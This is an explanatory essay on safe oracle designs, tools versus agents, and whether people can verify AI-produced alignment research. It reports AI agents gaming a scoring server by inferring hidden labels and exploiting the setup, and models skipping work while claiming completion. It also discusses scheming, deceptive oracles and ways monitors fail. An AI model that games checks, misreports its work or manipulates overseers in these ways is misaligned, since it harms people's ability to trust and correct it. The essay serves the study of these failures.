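Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to have no incentive to influence events. After the oracle answers a question, a random process occasionally hides the answer before anyone sees it, and an automatic system later scores the hidden answer against what happened. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

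If ε is the chance of erasure, then

expected reward = ε × expected score when nobody reads the answer + (1 − ε) × 0

The oracle's answer doesn't affect the second term. In the first term, the answer can't influence events because nobody has read it, so the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. If the chance of a run would be 20% without any forecast, its best answer is 20%. Persuading people to release it would not increase its reward, which would already be fixed at zero. This depends on the scoring system being secure, because an oracle that could tamper with its own score would have a reason to do so.

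In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. One company would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, the profit would be 70% of 6 plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned to predict 6, as intended, but after people read this the company made 7.8. An oracle optimizing for a self-fulfilling prediction would have output 10.5, which would have come true. The error on unread predictions fell to zero, but the error on read ones did not, so users get an answer that doesn't manipulate them but may be wrong once they have read it.

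This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask about a future risk, they want to use the prediction to keep it from coming true. A counterfactual oracle would tell them how likely a bank run is if nobody is warned, and the government could then guarantee deposits to prevent one.

### The cost of rare scoring

The network in the experiment learned only from the erased answers. If the process erases one answer in a hundred, an oracle needs a million questions to get 10,000 scores. Erasing more answers would speed up training, but users would receive fewer of them.

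When the oracle's answer is erased, people must also find out the real result without it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if people test the treatment even when they can't see the answer. For alignment, this could be dangerous. If the question is whether a training method would keep a superhuman AI under control, then after an erasure somebody would have to build that AI by that method without having seen any warning the oracle gave. The design is much better suited to questions about small experiments, where failure would do little harm.

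*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. Users could then read every answer. But the system must have an explicit planning model that its designers can edit, and the answers will be only as good as that model's predictions about a world where they are erased.

### When there are other predictors

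After an erasure, users might ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would then predict what happens after people read the second one's answer, which defeats the purpose of the erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should ask the question again.

A rule for one group of users wouldn't cover everyone else's models. Suppose a second newspaper has an AI that is good at guessing what the first newspaper's AI would say, and publishes the guess. The first AI's answer can then influence depositors even if nobody reads it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think a predictor would have to imagine a world with no powerful AI at all, which is a stricter requirement than a world with no malign AI.

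It is also hard to convince a language model that nobody will read its output. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model might conclude that something strange had happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer users to commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gives a particular result. The prompt would then report that result, which is unlikely but not suspicious. A model might still suspect that someone had tampered with the generator.

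Another option is to ask only about the past, which no prediction can change. The safest such questions concern the period between the end of the training data and the creation of the model, but that period is short and leaves little time for an alignment breakthrough.

### Honest answers that do harm

Even if an oracle has no goals and no incentive to influence events, people might carry out an answer that harms them. *Tools versus agents* describes asking an AI to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anybody would reject the first plan, so having people choose protects against it. Their choice protects them much less against a plan that looks as good as the second one but has a fault nobody can see.

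One way to limit the damage is to restrict what the oracle can say. The low-bandwidth oracle, the other design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, can only choose from a list of answers that people already believe to be safe. For example, it could pick which of several proposed research projects is most likely to succeed. People would fund that project and a randomly chosen one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one.

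This could be useful for alignment, since people would have read and approved every project on the list beforehand. But the oracle couldn't suggest a project nobody had thought of, and its answers could be self-fulfilling because people always see them.

Splitting a longer answer among several oracles brings back some of the danger. Suppose messages of up to five bits are safe, but answering a question takes ten bits because it has 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer. If nobody can check the first half before seeing the second, the two halves could together form a dangerous message.

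### Tools and agents

The best-known argument for building AI that only gives advice comes from Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing an institute that worked on the dangers of AI. He thought its researchers had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the user decide what to do. It has no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't pursuing a goal. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from what follows it, Karnofsky expected that even a very general AI could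 run as a tool. He thought such a tool might help so much with making AI safe that it would make earlier safety work obsolete.

He answered some obvious objections. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend how to collect it. If people wanted it to improve itself, they could run the process for a fixed number of rounds and get a new tool at the end. He accepted that someone might build an agent to gain power over rivals, but thought such a person was unlikely to take safety advice anyway.

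Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that a superhuman oracle would need a powerful internal search. Critics of Karnofsky extended this objection to both of his steps. The calculation can't try every action because there are far too many, so a tool that solved very hard problems would have to invent new methods. People needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to prove that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube. A tool that could match this would be doing original research, which is much less predictable than scoring routes.

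The tool's explanations are also a problem, because it has to select what to tell the user. A chess program's reason for a move, for example, may be a tree of billions of positions. If the tool selects whatever gives the user the most accurate beliefs, it is choosing its words for their effect on the user's mind. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that death is certain and imminent. If the patient gives up and dies as a result, the tool has made an accurate prediction and ended the disease at no cost.

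The critics show that a tool would need careful design, but they don't show that it would be as dangerous as an agent, since people can still decline to follow its advice.

### Why developers build agents anyway

Many people also expect agents to outperform tools, which could matter more than whether tools are safer. A program that trades shares can place thousands of orders in the time a person takes to approve one. Most software already acts without human approval, such as when a car adjusts its fuel mixture or a computer reallocates memory.

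Agents can also learn faster because they can choose what to observe. Suppose a training method works on small models but fails above some unknown size, and there are 1,000 possible sizes. An agent that always tests the middle of the remaining range will find the limit in about ten tests. Ten tests at randomly chosen sizes would leave about 170 possibilities on average.

Language models have made the boundary between tools and agents easier to cross. A short program can run any command a model writes, add the result to the text and have the model continue. The model has learned from text by people pursuing goals, so it can continue the text as such a person would. One critic of the tool proposal concludes that agency is the default in any capable system and hard to keep out.

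A system that estimates probabilities is just as easy to turn into an agent. A program could list a thousand possible actions, use the system to estimate the probability that each would achieve a goal, and carry out the one most likely to succeed. Rob Wiblin raised this objection when he interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours. Bengio agreed that it could be done and said he intended to do it. He also acknowledged that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals".

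### A predictor as supervisor or component

In the first stage of Bengio's two-stage plan, a predictor would supervise other companies' agents, using the guardrail described earlier to check their proposed actions, such as installing a software patch. The predictor doesn't need goals to do this. Bengio compares an untrustworthy AI monitor to a corruptible prison guard, and hopes that an honest predictor would be harder to corrupt.

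Later, the predictor would become the core of an agent. The surrounding program would use it to estimate the probability that an action would achieve the user's goal and meet a safety goal. But searching for effective actions can also find the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, it will almost certainly block a single harmful proposal, but an agent that searches through 50,000 harmful actions should find about five that it approves.

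Bengio would address this by using the same network to choose actions and judge their safety, and by training it to avoid actions whose safety it can't estimate well. He said in April 2026 that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety case could be extended to such an agent. But the guarantees in the paper he and his colleagues published in July don't cover agents built on the predictor, so the claim still needs a proof.

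Cost is another obstacle. Bengio accepted that supervising an agent with an equally capable predictor would roughly double the computing required, though he thought a specialised supervisor might need less. The full agent would need training on the same scale as the leading companies' models. Wiblin said this would cost billions of dollars, while LawZero had raised about $35 million. Critics he mentions worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

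### Does alignment research need an agent?

Some alignment research consists entirely of text, such as proofs, counterexamples and criticisms of plans, and a question-answering system can produce all of these. It would have to plan its reasoning but not act on anything outside its own calculations. A program can check a proof without waiting for events in the world, so a system that learns from proof checking gets no reward for influencing those events. The model produced the mathematics for the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in one attempt, which suggests how much such a system can do.

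One entrant in a contest for the best questions to put to an oracle suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on an alignment forum over a future period. When the answer was erased, researchers would write their posts as usual, and a program would compare them with the prediction. Otherwise, people could read the predicted posts early. This would save time but yield only what researchers were going to write anyway. If the oracle predicted a persuasive mistake, the whole field might also adopt it sooner.

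Experiments are harder to do by answering questions. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that even experiments don't require an agent, because a Scientist AI could choose them and people could run them. To learn which experiments are informative, the AI would repeatedly imagine an experiment, pick one of its theories, and predict what would happen if that theory were true. A second copy of the system would screen the proposed experiments for danger.

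In the earlier example of a method that fails above a certain size, an oracle could choose each of the ten tests for a person to run, and it would find the limit in as few tests as the agent. Choosing experiments well therefore doesn't require the ability to run them, and the agent's remaining advantage is speed.

How much that matters depends on the experiment. If each test means training a model for a week, an hour of human attention between tests makes little difference. But a lot of research on AI models consists of writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. If a project involves 1,000 such steps and a person spends five minutes on each, they will need about 83 hours, or two working weeks, to do what an agent might finish overnight.

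A research group could compromise by letting an agent run tests on an isolated computer while people decide what to test and what to conclude. This would recover most of the lost time. But the agent would write the code and report the results, and people would have to check both.

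## Could people tell whether an answer to the alignment problem was right?

People can check some parts of an answer to the alignment problem, such as a proof or a prediction about an experiment. They have no reliable way to check a complete answer, because the decisive test would be to build a superhuman AI by the proposed method and see what it did. Until then they have to rely on judgement, and alignment researchers disagree about how much to trust that judgement.

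### A client who can't judge the work

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) introduces the problem with a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. On a flat sheet, even three lines can't all be perpendicular to one another.

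John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that people who ask an AI to solve alignment will be like a client who hires an expert without knowing what they need or whether their request makes sense. A well-meaning expert might ignore the nonsense and do something useful. But the expert might also misjudge what the client wants, or deliver something that looks right and hide its faults.

In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a text predictor whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model writes the text that would usually follow such a question. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't planning to deceive anyone, so their manager decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer isn't a forecast of the plan's results. Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of the people who want to outsource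 alignment would spot this mistake, but he expects real mistakes to be subtler.

Ignorant clients also have trouble choosing an expert. A company run by people with bad taste can't fix its ugly cars by hiring a great designer, because it can't tell which designers are great. Likewise, someone who doesn't understand alignment can't tell whether a prompt has produced a real expert's reasoning or a confident imitation of it, or which of two answers to reward. Because they don't notice the failure, they have no reason to try again, so trial and error can't fix it.

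### Replies to the argument

People often pay successfully for work they couldn't do themselves. President Kennedy couldn't have designed a Moon rocket, but he could have offered a prize for a Moon landing, because anyone can see whether astronauts have landed. Louis XV could have offered a fortune for a smallpox vaccine, but in his time there was no standard way to test whether a medicine worked. Outsourcing a difficult job depends less on the client's skill than on whether the result is easy to check. This is only partly reassuring for alignment, because a badly aligned AI might behave well for as long as people could still correct it.

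A second reply is that checking is often easier than doing. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike gives the example of software. People are bad at finding all the faults in a large program, but if a model points out a possible fault, confirming it is much easier than finding it would have been. Leike applied this principle to alignment research in OpenAI's 2022 plan. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* objects that alignment research is difficult to evaluate at present, though better tools might make it easier.

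In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth suggests that his disagreement with Paul Christiano stems from Christiano's view that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth traces this intuition to a class of problems called NP, for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku. Many problems are not like this. For example, no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop running.

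However, a client doesn't need to be able to check every possible answer. If someone asks for a program that stops and receives one that will stop only if arithmetic contains a contradiction, they can reject it and ask for a simpler one. People could likewise reject any alignment proposal they didn't fully understand. This policy is sensible because rejecting good proposals would waste computing time, but accepting a bad one could be disastrous. It fails when a flawed proposal seems easy to understand.

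In cryptography, once someone has demonstrated an attack on a cipher, others can check it fairly easily. But no one has proved that AES, a widely used cipher, is secure. People trust it because experts spent decades learning how ciphers fail and haven't found a practical way to break this one. Checking a claimed flaw is much easier than checking that no flaws exist, and anyone about to build a superhuman AI would need to check that their answer to the alignment problem has no flaws.

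The objection also seems to apply to human researchers. If nobody can recognise a correct solution, then people can't solve alignment either, because they have to judge their own work and convince their colleagues. One reviewer of Wentworth's post adds that a person who had fully solved the problem would then be no more convincing than one who hadn't. By this argument, if today's researchers would succeed given much more time, they would probably also succeed with the help of many AIs of roughly human ability.

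The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an essay that is fairly hopeful about AI help. He points out that people judge a colleague's work partly by what they know about the colleague. If a researcher is honestly trying to get things right, reviewers only have to catch honest errors. Carlsmith thinks this kind of evidence may be harder to get about an AI, in which case reviewers would have to examine its work more closely. Checking is therefore difficult for both human and AI work, but probably more so for AI.

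### Improving human understanding first

Wentworth concludes that people who hope to use AI for alignment should first learn more about alignment themselves. He thinks partial knowledge would help, because a manager who had thought about several ways AI could go wrong would be more likely to question the answer in his example. But the knowledge has to be about AI much smarter than people, and he expects most tricks that work on current models to fail on such AI. He admits that nobody is likely to become a true expert soon, because there are no such systems to study.

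Better tools could prevent some mistakes. In a story Wentworth tells, pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the one next to it, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the lever. But a designer has to know about a mistake to prevent it, so the tools depend on the same understanding.

Many supporters of automated research agree that people should work on alignment now, partly so that they can judge AI's work later. The practical disagreement is about how much understanding is enough. The sketch exaggerates the problem because its client knows nothing, whereas the people checking alignment proposals would include the field's best researchers. But Carlsmith notes that those researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

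### How often would reviewers be wrong?

In the earlier example of review by approval, only about 9% of the accepted proposals were right. More generally, if reviewers accept every right proposal,

share of accepted proposals that are right = g / (g + (1 − g) × f)

where g is the fraction of all proposals that are right, and f is the fraction of flawed ones that reviewers accept.

| Proposals that are right | Flawed proposals accepted | Accepted proposals that are right |
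|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 92% |

A second team that also accepts 1% of flawed proposals would raise the share from 9% to 91% if its mistakes were independent of the first team's. If it accepted half of the flawed proposals that the first team had accepted, the share would be only 17%. If both teams believed the same false assumption, the second review might not raise the share at all.

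The last row of the table shows why it matters who writes the proposals. When one proposal in ten is right, the original reviewers are good enough. A careful human researcher with a good record might be right that often, so a field could work well for years with reviewers who would be overwhelmed by a machine producing thousands of mostly wrong ideas.

Selecting proposals for persuasiveness makes things worse. If an AI submits only drafts it expects reviewers to accept, the share of accepted proposals that are right stays at about 9%, as with training on approval, but reviewers lose a warning sign because they no longer have to reject nearly everything. If the AI also learns to rewrite flawed drafts until 20% of them would pass, the share falls to 0.5%, as in the first row.

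These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Researchers could estimate f by slipping proposals with known flaws into the review process. To be 95% confident that f was below 0.1%, they would need reviewers to reject about 3,000 such proposals in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of flaw that someone already knew how to create.

### Research that experiments can test

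Carlsmith argues that people can evaluate some alignment research much better than the rest. Research is easiest to evaluate when a number measures success, such as how often a model deceives its users. Most natural science is harder to evaluate because people have to interpret results and choose between explanations, but further experiments and mathematics usually settle the matter eventually. People have neither kind of check when they need to judge what he calls conceptual research. They can only think and argue about it, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting, and he considers humanity's record in such subjects fairly weak.

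Whether research counts as conceptual here depends on how people check its ideas, not on the kind of thinking that produced them. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it wouldn't count as conceptual research because it made predictions that others could test.

Alignment research includes both experimental and conceptual work. Experiments have shown, for instance, that training a model not to write down its intention to cheat can hide the cheating without stopping it. An argument that a superhuman AI would be safe is largely conceptual, because people have to judge the argument before they build the AI.

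Carlsmith would automate the testable part of alignment research first. Anthropic has already had AI agents reduce measurable failures such as deception. Carlsmith's goal is what Leike called an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that building it won't require major new ideas that experiments can't test. He argues that automated experimental research would help automate conceptual research, because AIs could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of checking arguments.

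He suggests several such experiments. One AI could argue for a true answer and another for a false one, to see whether a judge who doesn't know the answer at the start reaches the true one. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and measure how many of those readers catch them with AI help. To learn how a model will do on problems too hard to grade, they could train it on easy problems and test it on slightly harder ones that people can still grade.

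### Does the first kind of research lead to the second?

The experiments would show which checking methods work on questions with known answers, but not whether those methods would also work on conceptual alignment research. Critics raised three difficulties on this point in the forum discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*.

First, the model might be a human simulator, producing research that looks good to people instead of research that is good. It would then pass Carlsmith's test on the slightly harder problems and fail only on the hardest ones, where people couldn't detect the failure.

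The second concerns omissions. A researcher can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has missed something important, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that other fields have much the same problem. A company that wants a better design for its language models also can't be sure that an AI has suggested everything it could, but it can test each suggestion and keep whatever works. That is a good answer for product design, where an overlooked improvement only costs money, but in a safety argument the overlooked point may be the reason the AI is dangerous.

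The third is that ordinary experiments also depend on untested concepts. One critic found two figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb chemical signals, roughly one millisecond and roughly ten. Repeating the experiments would presumably have given the same two figures. The critic thought they differed because one experiment had measured something else, apparently how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells. Similarly, a test of a model's honesty might give the same result every time but measure only whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

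Carlsmith accepted that science needs this kind of thinking, but pointed out that an experiment could test the explanation once someone suggests it. The critic answered that people would still have to trust the AI to suggest it. This seems right, and it limits Carlsmith's argument. Automated experiments would probably give people better tools for finding errors in conceptual research, and might reveal that some tools don't work, but ordinary experiments can't settle the final judgement about a superhuman AI.

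### What a formal proof would establish

A computer can check a proof regardless of how persuasive it is, and could do so for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if one were found. If an AI could prove that another AI was safe, people might not need to judge the argument, but they would still have to judge whether the proof was about the right thing.

Suppose an AI proves that a network controlling a company's computers will never issue a delete command without a person's approval. This is far better than a million successful tests because it covers every possible input. But the network could destroy a file by overwriting it with zeros, or get approval to delete it by falsely describing it as a duplicate. The proof doesn't rule out either, since neither involves an unapproved delete command.

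Someone could try to prove a broader statement, such as that the network will never destroy anything valuable without informed consent. To do so, they would have to define "valuable" and "informed" mathematically and connect the definitions to what happens in the world. Mathematicians agree on an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis even though no one has proved it, but alignment has no such agreed statement.

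A proof also depends on its assumptions. It might assume that the hardware works as specified, that nobody retrains the network later, and that people use it only with certain tools. Suppose that a proof limits the chance of catastrophe to one in a billion if its assumptions are true, and that there is a 95% chance that they are. Without further information, the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe is

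0.95 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5%

A stronger proof from the same assumptions would barely change this figure. The safety theorem for Scientist AI is a real example of the same dependence on assumptions. Its proof is short, but its value relies on informal arguments that two numbers are small.

Formal methods can help with alignment more than some researchers think. These researchers object that people still need an informal argument that the definitions match what they care about, but a reader who trusts the proof checker can ignore thousands of pages of reasoning and concentrate on the definitions and assumptions, which may be only a few pages long. Proofs can also keep people from pursuing impossible plans. A proof that the seven lines can't exist would have helped the client in the sketch, and the theorems about eliciting latent knowledge similarly show that researchers shouldn't expect a guarantee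 from feedback on a system's behaviour alone.

### Errors that nobody intended

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how research by AI agents could convince people that a dangerous system was safe even if no AI wanted to mislead them. In its scenario, each generation of agents helps to study the next. Their research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, people deploy the new agents, which then help to assess their successors.

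Producing the assessment involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. An example is deciding how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a much larger one. If people grade these tasks during training, the agents will learn the graders' mistakes, and reviewers with the same beliefs will miss them.

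An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is right. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being a schemer, and it passes ten safety tests. A harmless model would always pass, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong in a way that lets a scheming model pass every time. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 41, a hundred times higher. Running a thousand more tests based on the same theory would hardly change that chance. Bowkis and colleagues mention the persona selection model, discussed earlier, as an example of a theory that many papers might share.

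Human research has these problems too, but researchers give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training on people's approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. AIs may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human would make them. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would show the tested model what the test was for. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and they can produce far more research than people have time to read carefully. Eventually, their arguments might use concepts that people can't understand.

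Other sciences recover from mistakes like these through further experiments. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and physicists eventually abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. With a superhuman AI, people might discover that an assessment was wrong only when the disaster it was supposed to prevent happens.

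This is a strong argument that such errors are possible, but it doesn't establish how common they would be. According to the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. Those results show that the models of early 2026 often produced misleading work, and that people could catch it, at least on tasks where they knew the correct outcome.

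Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. One is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, which raises the same doubts as Carlsmith's experiments. The other is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably, as in a debate where the judge has to examine only one disputed step. But some of the smaller judgements would still be difficult, and current methods don't cover how to combine uncertain answers that share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues also propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would replace the invented 1% in the reviewer example with a measurement, though only for errors that the first team's agent could devise.

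### Lack of effort and honest mistakes

An AI might give a wrong answer because it isn't really trying to get the right one, or because it tries and fails. Suppose researchers ask two AIs to test a training method on ten models of different sizes. The first tests only three of the models but reports that the method works on all ten. The second tests all ten, reports the results accurately, and concludes that the method will also work on a superhuman model. But the method stops working just above the largest size tested.

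The first AI's failure is easier to discover because its records show only three tests, which someone could see without understanding the method. The second AI's records are complete, and a good human researcher might have drawn the same conclusion. To find its error, someone would have to realise that larger models differ in a way that matters, and that might be the discovery the research needed.

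Many users have seen the first kind of failure. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes its author's experience with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often skipped the difficult parts and then wrote reports that implied they had finished. When asked directly whether it had completed all its instructions, a model would usually say right away that it hadn't. The author interpreted this as a learned habit of appearing successful and saw no sign of a coherent plan to do harm.

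Using another copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but not reliably. Some reports convinced the reviewer that unfinished work was finished, occasionally even when the reviewer's instructions named the exact type of cheating to look for. Work that involved cheating could also get better reviews than honest work that had achieved more. These are one researcher's impressions of models that have since been replaced, often working on unusually difficult tasks.

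Asking an AI whether it finished the job is much less useful for catching honest mistakes. An AI that believes its conclusion will say so, and researchers who check its internal state for deception will find none. Evidence that it worked hard may make people less careful. A second copy is likely to share the belief that caused the mistake, so its agreement adds little evidence.

Companies also have more reason to fix the first problem, because customers notice unfinished work and complain. A Redwood Research author thought there was about a 70% chance that the overselling would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar behaviour to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree. Less overselling would be an improvement, but it would not show that the conclusions were right, and people who distrusted AI research because of its obvious faults might start to trust it too soon.

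The two causes can be hard to tell apart. A vague answer to a conceptual question might come from a model that could do better or from one that couldn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ended, so that the researchers know the right answers but the AI doesn't. If an agent follows every instruction and still reaches the wrong conclusion in three projects out of ten, its mistakes are probably honest, and people know roughly how often to expect them. This error rate would be less reliable for a superhuman AI, because every finished project concerns a system that people could already build.

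## What happened when AI systems were set to do alignment research?

In 2026, AI agents beat human researchers on alignment problems where a program could score every attempt. They did badly when they had to match a new human discovery or write a paper that experts would accept. These agents write code and run experiments, so the results are better evidence about whether AI can do alignment research than about whether systems that only answer questions are safe.

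### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

If AI becomes much more capable than people, people will have to train it with judgements that are worse than its own. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem. A weak model stands in for people and labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. The strong model may learn to repeat the weak model's mistakes. But it may already have the ability to do better, and even poor labels may be enough to bring that ability out.

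OpenAI's Superalignment team studied weak-to-strong generalization in its December 2023 paper. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to achieve it. Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic since the first paper, co-authored the second.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

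The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model gets 74% after training on the weak model's labels. The PGR is (74 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.7. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

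In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The weak model had half a billion weights and the strong one had four billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including a form of the unsupervised elicitation described earlier. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

The researchers then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem. Each had an isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a place to upload code. The agents could send predictions as often as they liked to a separate server, which held the correct labels and returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

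One of their methods, which reached 0.78, treats the weak model as an unreliable witness. It estimates how often the weak model is right about each sort of example, then combines this with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the weak model prefers reply A, and it is right about 70% of the time on such examples, but the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

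0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 37%

The method therefore favors B, even though the weak model chose A. If the weak model were right 95% of the time, the same calculation would give A a probability of 83%. The agents trained the strong model on these corrected labels, used the result to improve their estimates of the weak model's reliability, and repeated the process.

The comparison with people somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers tuned methods that others had invented, while the agents could invent their own. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. And because the agents could submit as many predictions as they wanted, they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Still, these differences seem unlikely to account for the whole gap between 0.23 and 0.97.

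The agents' results depended heavily on how the researchers organised them. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their PGR was only about triple the human PGR, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could choose their own steps, they tended to test an idea on a small scale before committing to a full experiment.

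### Would the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers tested the two most promising methods on two new tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions and code were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

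They also used Anthropic's own training systems to train Claude Sonnet 4 with the method that corrects the weak model's labels. The score rose by half a point, which was small enough to be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured Sonnet's opinions too crudely, since they tried only one way of asking for them. But they also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with. One trial of a method that hadn't been the best one can't show which explanation is right.

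### How the agents gamed the score

Agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and had the strong model use that answer and ignore its teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, although the experiment was supposed to represent a situation in which nobody can check. Others retrained the same method many times and kept the luckiest result, or deduced some of the hidden labels from small changes in their scores.

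The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to game, but they hadn't predicted any of these tricks. When they blocked one, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used the tricks, and the researchers recommended testing every promising method on data the agents had never been able to use.

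*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) reports a small experiment in November in which GPT-6.1 Sol was asked to make a model safe again after someone had altered it to stop refusing harmful requests. Under a similar rule, the agent could test its work repeatedly on 338 questions but could use the other 337 only after committing to a final version.

### Ten alignment failures

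In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical job of training small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each kind, the human researchers chose three to five benchmarks (standard tests with automatic scoring).

Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before testing a method, an agent had to write a short paper describing it. A monitoring model read the code to check that it matched the paper and that the agent wasn't using test questions or copying a stronger model's behaviour. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

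A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so one weak result lowered it more than it would lower an ordinary average. If a method closes 90%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is 42%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

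| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
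| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

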